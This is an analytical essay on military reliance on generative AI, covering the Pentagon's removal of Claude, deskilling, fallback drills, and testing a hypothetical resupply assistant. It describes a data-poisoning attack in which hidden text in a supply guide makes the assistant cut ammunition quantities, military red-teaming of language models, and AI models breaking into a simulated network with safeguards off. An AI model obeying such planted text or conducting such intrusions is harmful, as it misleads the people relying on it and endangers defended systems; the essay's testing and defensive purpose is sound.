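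On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Unless the full court steps in, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in their defence work.

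### What users did next

Several civilian agencies lost access to Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order. Three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A fallback plan should start with a list of these, but staff were drawing it up after the decision to switch off Claude.

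A Pentagon memo in early March gave units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The chief information officer would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, so a unit that requested one was in effect admitting that it could not do the work without Claude. The unit also had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

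Within about two weeks, some staff were searching large datasets by hand in Excel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Others stalled or prepared to return to Claude, expecting a settlement. Software developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one senior official said they should not have relied on a single tool. Maven was harder to change because some of its prompts and workflows were built with Claude Code. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

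The move went faster than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by 11 September, a few days after the 180 days ran out, the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Conditions were unusually favourable, because Anthropic had offered its models at nominal cost, with engineering support, during the handover, and rival companies were eager to take the work. Forces fighting Iran also kept using Claude after the ban. If an enemy cut a data link, there would be no notice and no such support. None of these accounts includes measurements of how much slower the Excel users were or how many errors they made, so the episode can't be used to quantify how much switching hurt performance.

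The Pentagon's abstention was also selective. News reports cited by the California court indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, while other units were removing Claude. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials in October cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos and its cyber abilities as evidence of the harm the exclusion could do.

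### Whether people can still do the work

The staff who went back to Excel had presumably learned to search data that way before Claude arrived. Staff hired a few years later might not know how. One of the clearest measurements of this kind of loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares bowel examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

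These experienced doctors' detection rate appears to have fallen by about a fifth within months. The study was not randomised. It compared patients from different periods, so other changes at the centres might explain part of the drop. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The software recognised images rather than writing text, so the result is only suggestive for an analyst who stops reading reports.

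Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, expect a similar loss among commanders. They teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School and draw on Aristotle's view that people develop practical judgement by exercising it. A commander who repeatedly defers to a system, particularly under time pressure, builds a habit of deferring instead. On this argument, even an accurate system does harm, because the commander gets worse at the decisions the system cannot handle. They offer no data. They also accept that someone who habitually ignores a useful tool lacks prudence, so they recommend training against overreliance rather than going without AI.

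A fallback plan has to assume that unaided staff will be slower and make more errors than they did before the tool arrived, which raises the unaided error rate in the earlier formula. A headquarters can measure the decline only by having staff do the work without the tool.

For the brigade's summary, that would mean that on some nights two analysts read the reports and write the page without the assistant. The search function has to be off as well, so that the analysts also practise finding the reports. Someone other than the shift leader should pick the nights, since a shift leader will naturally choose quiet ones. At least one of the analysts should be a recent arrival who has never written the page by hand. On some nights the network should be down too, so that reports come in by radio and the analysts have to decide which to take first.

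If the brigade did this once a week, with three shifts taking turns, each shift would practise about 17 times a year. If the assisted summary normally needs one analyst, the practice would take 52 extra analyst-nights a year. A monthly schedule would take 12, but each shift would practise only four times a year, and an analyst on leave for two of those nights would practise only twice. Nobody seems to have measured how much practice this skill needs, so a brigade should start with more and cut back if the handwritten pages stay good.

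Practice at working without AI can't make up for a much smaller staff. With Maven's help, the 18th Airborne Corps' cell of 20 people matched a 2003 cell that had about 100 times as many. If Maven failed and the 20 worked at the older cell's pace per person, they would prepare about 10 targets in the time the 2003 cell took to prepare 1,000. The commander should therefore decide in advance which few targets to prioritize if Maven fails.

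### The price of abstaining

That comparison is also the most striking argument against going without AI, because a force that refused such tools might need a hundred times as many people. It probably overstates AI's contribution, because sensors, networks and databases have all improved since 2003, and because the corps tested its cell in exercises while the older one was fighting a war. Still, the saving would be large even if the true ratio were ten to one.

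The US Air Force has compared software and people more directly in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which both work out courses of action for the same battle-management problems. Major General Robert Claude described one 2025 round in which the software produced ten options in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, making the software roughly 300 times faster per option. But some of the software's plans would not have worked because they did not account for details such as whether a sensor suited the weather.

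A plan that uses the wrong sensor for the weather looks as complete as one that uses the right sensor, so someone has to check each option against the weather. At two minutes per option, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the people needed to write three plans themselves. The AI's speed is useful only if officers check a few options or if ordinary software rules out the impossible ones first.

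The machines did much better in a later round. The Air Force reported that they produced recommendations up to 90 percent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes. It also reported that 97 percent of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's. On those figures, a staff working without the software would have been slower and wrong about half the time, which is strong evidence for using it on problems of this type.

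The gap between people and machines in the Air Force's DASH experiment is probably smaller than it looks. The Air Force compared people with the best of several tools, and with a limited number of problems, some of that tool's lead will be luck. As far as the published results show, the experiment also included no enemy tampering with the data. The tools were not necessarily language models, so the 97 percent figure is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would draft plans. The experiment does show that a headquarters cannot assume its unaided staff are a safe standard for judging the machine.

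Stiles and Netessine's 17 percent estimate gives a rough idea of how much office work would lose by going without generative AI. It is an estimate of potential gains, made before most of the workforce had the tools, and it doesn't subtract the time people spend checking the output.

### Bans that people ignore

Banning a tool doesn't guarantee that people stop using it. Stiles and Netessine report that in early 2025, Pentagon employees used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on military computers, which stayed connected to servers in China for days. They treat the episode as a reason why the Pentagon had to adopt its own generative AI, but it is weaker evidence that bans cause unapproved use. DeepSeek had just become famous, so some of the employees may just have been curious, and the Pentagon had no general ban on generative AI at the time.

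The reaction to the Claude ban is better evidence, since staff were slow to comply even with an explicit order, many because they thought the alternatives were worse. Unapproved use is also more dangerous than approved use of the same kind of model. A soldier who pastes a patrol report into a public chatbot may be sending it to a foreign server, nobody logs the request, and the colleague who receives the summary has no reason to check it for a model's mistakes. A headquarters that counted this as work done without AI would be using the table for the wrong design.

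Blocking known AI websites on military networks helps, but it doesn't cover personal phones. Reducing the temptation probably matters more. If a brigade bans the assistant and still wants its one analyst on duty to condense sixty reports by six in the morning, she has a strong reason to use something else. The brigade can add a second analyst, accept a shorter page that covers only the most important patrols, or offer an approved tool for the less sensitive part of the work.

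## Testing a design before fielding and watching it in use

In their report for the Mack Institute, Stiles and Netessine want a team to run a red-teaming exercise as soon as it has worked out which steps of a task generative AI could take over. The team would try out attacks on the tool under all three designs and trace the effect of each attack through the rest of the unit's work. They don't say how to run the exercise or what to measure. A commander would probably want to know how many wrong actions the unit takes, how long it takes someone to notice the fault, how much of the work gets done and how long recovery takes.

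Discussing the scenarios around a table takes few resources, but it can't measure how long people take to notice a fault, because the organiser has just told them about it. To measure that in a live trial, the team borrows a trial copy of the tool or has a tester in another room type the outputs it would produce. The people who would do the job then work through a batch of old requests while the testers introduce one fault at a time without warning. Each design needs its own crew, since people who have already seen a fault will look for it.

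### A resupply-request assistant

Suppose a brigade is considering an AI assistant for resupply requests. Companies send messages saying what they need. The assistant would look up the items in a supply guide, fill in a form and address it to the depot. Between noon and six, 120 messages arrive. The depot loads the night convoy at six, and a request that misses it waits a day.

Under full automation, the assistant sends the forms itself, and the brigade has moved its two supply clerks to other work. Under collaboration, two clerks check each form against the message, at five minutes a form. Under abstention, two clerks write the forms by hand, at ten minutes each. Clerks who normally only review are out of practice and need 15 minutes to write a form. The assistant gets 2 percent of forms wrong, reviewers miss 40 percent of those errors, and clerks working by hand get 5 percent wrong. These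 numbers, like every entry in the table, are invented.

On an ordinary afternoon, both designs that use the assistant get all 120 forms to the depot, with about two wrong under full automation and one under collaboration. Abstention gets 72 there, with four wrong. The testers then try three faults. In the first, jamming cuts the link to the model from noon to five, though radio messages still arrive. In the second, the supplier permanently withdraws the tool. In the third, somebody has hidden text in the supply guide that makes the assistant cut every ammunition quantity to a tenth, which affects 30 of the 120 requests.

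| Scenario | Full automation | Collaboration | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled until five | 2 wrong; noticed in 30 minutes; 100% sent by six; recovered in 5 hours | 2 wrong; noticed at once; 53% sent; recovered in 8 hours | 4 wrong; 60% sent; no change |
| Removed for good | None wrong; noticed in 30 minutes; 0% sent; 10 days until borrowed clerks arrive | 2 wrong; noticed at once; 40% sent; 7 days until clerks regain their speed | 4 wrong; 60% sent; no change |
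| Corrupted guide | 32 wrong; noticed in 12 hours, when the trucks arrive; 100% sent; recovered in 30 hours, with the next convoy | 1 wrong; noticed in 1 hour; 100% sent; recovered in 2 hours | 4 wrong; 60% sent; no change |

When the tool is only disabled, full automation does best, because the assistant sends all the waiting forms within minutes of the link returning at five o'clock. Under collaboration, the clerks write slowly for five hours and then have one hour to check drafts, and they finish fewer requests than clerks who never had the tool. But if the link came back at seven, full automation would get no requests onto the convoy, collaboration would get 48 and abstention 72. The testers should therefore try outages of several lengths.

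Abstention does best when the supplier withdraws the tool, but it leaves the brigade with 48 unsent requests every ordinary afternoon. Collaboration does best against the altered guide because a clerk who compares the form with the message can see that the quantity is wrong. She could not see the error if the attacker had changed a stock figure that she also relies on.

The number of scenarios each design wins depends on which scenarios the testers thought of, so it is a poor basis for choosing. The brigade has to judge how likely each fault is and how much harm a missed request would do. It can also split the task, for example by automating requests for water, keeping review for ammunition, and having the clerks write all the forms by hand one afternoon a week. The next trial should test that mixed design separately.

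One afternoon is also too short to measure errors, because the difference between one wrong form and two is mostly luck. Testers can learn more by planting errors in the drafts. If clerks miss 6 of 30 planted errors, the miss rate is 20 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent. Narrowing that range takes more planted errors, spread over several shifts.

### Following a wrong form

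To trace an effect, testers need a map of what information passes between whom. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, propose drawing the task as parallel lanes, one for each person or machine, and marking every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst lists the ways the exchange could fail and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

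Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary tool that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into an airport's queue. If the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, she may follow it blindly or start ignoring the tool. A test of the tool's accuracy would find neither problem. The paper gives no evidence that the method finds failures other methods miss.

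In the resupply example, a wrong ammunition form passes from the assistant to the depot, then to a truck, then to a gun battery, which discovers at midnight that it has only a tenth of its usual shells. The depot is the most useful handoff to watch. A clerk there who sees a battery ask for 10 rounds instead of its usual 100 can phone to check, which could cut the time to notice the error from 12 hours to one. This check takes almost no effort and requires no change to the AI, but it only works if somebody tells the depot that software now writes the forms.

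### Chatbots in military medicine

Military red-teaming originally tested plans and assumptions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it from Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century to a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth, which was founded after intelligence failures in Iraq and trained officers to challenge accepted thinking. Red-teaming of AI is often narrower, with people typing requests into a model and recording what goes wrong.

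The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office ran an exercise of that narrower kind in autumn 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

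The participants were volunteers who used fictional patients, and the organisers hid the models' names so that a maker's reputation would not sway anyone. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025), officials said some findings concerned demographic bias but gave few other details. They planned to turn the results into test datasets for future vendors and to write a playbook for other parts of the department.

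People who know the work are good at finding failures that engineers would not think of, and 800 findings are useful as test cases. They don't give an error rate, because a finding may have happened once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. The participants were also looking for faults, unlike a doctor reading a summary between patients. The exercise therefore does little to help the military choose between AI summaries that a clinician reviews and no AI. To compare those options, the office would have needed to plant errors in summaries given to busy clinicians and compare their performance with that of clinicians reading the original notes.

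### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can look inside the model. In March 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called SABER to find out how well such attacks work in the field. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) describes a 24-month effort to build a model red team and run it through repeated exercises. The targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years, so any results will bear only indirectly on chatbots and planning tools.

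DARPA will form the red team from several contractors with different skills. The agency's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team will receive different amounts of information about the system, to see how much an attacker's access matters. The team must also consider several sensors at once, since an attack that blinds a camera may fail against a vehicle that also uses a laser scanner.

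Proposals for DARPA's SABER programme were due in May 2025, so it should run until at least mid-2027. DARPA's public pages describe the programme's aims and methods but give no results, and the *SABER* page says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

A brigade can use access levels in its own tests now. For the resupply assistant, one tester could attack with only a captured radio, and another with a contractor's login to the supply guide. If only the tester with the login succeeds, the brigade should focus on controlling who can edit the guide.

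### The Army's prototype network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, did well in early field tests while its security was poor. NGC2 includes much more than a generative model. *Army Modernization* (2026), from Congress's auditors at GAO, describes four layers: applications for soldiers, the data these share, computing hardware, and the radios and satellite links between them. Hardware and communications accounted for about 89 percent of the $3.3 billion requested for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026. Its security record is therefore evidence about the kind of network that will host generative tools, but reveals very little about any language model.

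Anduril, the company leading the prototype, said it had the system working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. It also described a live-fire exercise in which crews with the new software fired within seconds while crews with older equipment had delays. But on 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing."

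BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. Some outside companies' applications ran on it without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

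This system would have passed a trial that timed the guns. The missing log matters especially for the measures used in the resupply test. If somebody alters the supply guide and there is no log, the brigade can't tell who did it or which forms went out afterwards.

The Army says it fixed the problems quickly. Within a month of the memo, Collins (2025) reported in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said its security process had helped the company sort the flaws and put protections in place. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. In MeriTalk's *Army Sprints to Deploy Next Gen C2 in 30 Months*, Brandon Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, described a more drastic repair. He said "We burned down everything that we built in the beginning"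 and that a new process had replaced it.

Joseph Welch, who oversaw the programme, said in November 2025 that approving a new application now took days instead of nearly a year, according to the transcript in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). But a version of the annual defence bill in Congress would have withheld half the programme's funds until the Army offered proof that the system worked, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

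By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and each went through code scans and a risk assessment before use. During one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised. Poor connections temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the system, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

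Automatic quarantine is a sensible use of full automation, because the Army can restore an application it has isolated by mistake. But a quarantine is still an outage for the soldiers who depend on the application, whether or not an enemy was involved. A unit should rehearse losing a tool to its own defences. Some soldiers had whiteboards to fall back on, mainly because they were new to the system, and they may well stop carrying them as they get used to the tablets.

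The memo is partly good news, because security assessments are meant to find such faults in prototypes. The evidence that the faults were repaired is thinner, because it comes mostly from the officials and companies responsible. GAO found that, after a test in early 2026, the Army's evaluators wrote that later events would review the system's vulnerabilities and its performance on degraded networks. In May a larger exercise included cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*. In October Anduril won a five-year Army contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend NGC2 to more units, starting with I Corps, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. The published accounts of the May exercise do not include the number of attacks that succeeded or how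 long soldiers took to notice them.

### What a test of the model leaves out

*Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on responsible generative AI, found that most evaluations are static and limited to single tasks. Few cover failures of whole systems in which agents use tools. Static tests are cheap, easy to repeat and useful for rejecting weak models, but they don't show how a model performs when a depot clerk uses it to meet a deadline.

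A better model can let more errors through if the people checking its work become less careful. Suppose an update cuts the share of wrong forms from 4 to 2 percent, and the clerks, seeing fewer errors, relax and miss 60 percent of them instead of 20. Out of 1,000 forms, 12 wrong ones now reach the depot, compared with 8 before, although a test of the model alone would show that its errors had halved.

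The Air Force's DASH experiments come closer to testing the whole arrangement. In a recent two-week round, a crew of Air Force and Space Force operators worked with competing AI tools while researchers collected data on their workload. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that government-owned software let the rival tools run in one test environment. That environment would make it fairly easy to have one crew work without any tool and to tamper with another crew's data. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* warns that allied drills such as Talisman Sabre 2025, where forces tried out decision-support software, make the tools look better than they are because the drills have no opponent.

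### Why a pass expires

The US military rates new equipment on a nine-point scale of technology readiness, from basic principles to proven use in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI system can reach the seventh level, a prototype demonstrated in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want extra checks on data, oversight and whether users understand the tool. They also warn that a system can be ready when fielded and become "un-ready" later.

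This could happen with the resupply assistant in several ordinary ways. The supplier may replace the model overnight. A newly attached battalion may use abbreviations that are new to the assistant. The two clerks from the trial may rotate out, and their replacements may never have seen the assistant make a mistake.

A test result can also become outdated when nothing in the headquarters has changed, because attackers get better tools. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences. Two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

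The network had no human defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result therefore does not show that these models can break into a defended military network. But a network that had passed this test against GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed it against the newer models, even if the network itself had not changed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

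A buyer can prepare for this in the contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon set standard safety thresholds when it buys a model and keep testing throughout the model's life. A buyer can also require notice before the supplier changes the model, and access to the old version while the unit repeats its tests. If the supplier agrees to neither, the unit can't tell when its test results stopped applying.

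### Signs to watch

Once a tool is in use, the easiest evidence to collect is how reviewers behave. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, but most such patterns also have a harmless explanation.

Suppose clerks normally reject 5 percent of the assistant's forms and the figure falls to 2 percent, while they still wrongly reject 1 percent of correct forms. The model's error rate may have fallen from 5 percent to 1.25 percent, with clerks still missing a fifth of its errors, so that about one form in 400 reaches the depot wrong. Or the model's error rate may still be 5 percent and clerks now miss four fifths of its errors, so that one form in 25 reaches the depot wrong. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, but planted errors can show which is happening, because clerks who are checking less carefully will miss more of those too.

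| Sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks reject fewer forms | The model has improved | Clerks have stopped looking | Plant errors and count the misses |
| Reviews get shorter | Clerks know the forms better | Clerks approve without reading | Log whether they open the original message |
| Clerks reject more forms | Units are sending unusual requests | Somebody has tampered with the data, or clerks have lost trust in the tool | Have a second clerk recheck some of the rejected forms |
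| The depot queries more forms | The depot has new staff | Wrong forms are getting through | Call the units that sent the requests |
| Handwritten practice takes longer | The clerks are new | The fallback is decaying | Compare with the same clerks' earlier practice |

Review times are easy to fake. If a supervisor reprimands clerks for approving forms in 30 seconds, they will leave each form open for five minutes and do something else. The figures are more useful if the brigade responds to short times by cutting the workload, since a clerk who rushes usually has too many forms.

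### Changing the degree of reliance

Before a unit moves a task towards full automation, it should have measured the error rate for that task and run its fallback successfully, and the actions involved should be reversible or do little harm. As a rough guide, 300 correct forms in a row give about 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below 1 percent, provided the forms resemble those to come. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 correct forms in a row, or 25 of the brigade's afternoons. Somebody also has to check each form properly against a source the assistant didn't use, because otherwise the run shows only that nobody found a mistake.

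Bringing back full checks should take much less than relaxing them. The brigade could return to checking every form as soon as the supplier changes the model, clerks miss more than an agreed share of planted errors, the logs stop recording, or the depot finds two wrong forms of the same kind in a day. These thresholds are judgement calls, and a unit should write them down before fielding, when nobody is yet tired or attached to the tool.

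A fallback that triggers too easily is open to exploitation, though. An enemy who learns that two odd forms switch off the assistant can send two odd requests before every attack, and a brigade that falls back to handwriting sends at most 60 percent of its requests. The fallback should therefore be partial where possible, so that a fault in ammunition forms doesn't stop the automated requests for water. It should also end after a few hours unless an officer renews it.

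The clerk on duty should be allowed to stop the tool at her own desk without asking anyone, because she will often see the problem first and a mistaken stop only slows the work. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, argued in another context that commanders should decide how much risk to accept when their radios give away their position. By the same logic, the brigade's supply officer, who knows what the next operation needs, should decide whether the stop applies to the whole brigade. The officer should also have to get a technician's explanation of the fault before switching the tool back on.

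Browne and Bailey ask for a fallback or "kill switch" and a way for operators to report problems. Both have to work without the network. If the switch is a setting on a distant server, or the order to fall back arrives over a link the enemy is jamming, the clerks won't be able to switch over when they need to. A brigade can test the fallback in an evening by ordering it over the radio at an inconvenient hour and timing how long the first handwritten form takes to reach the depot.
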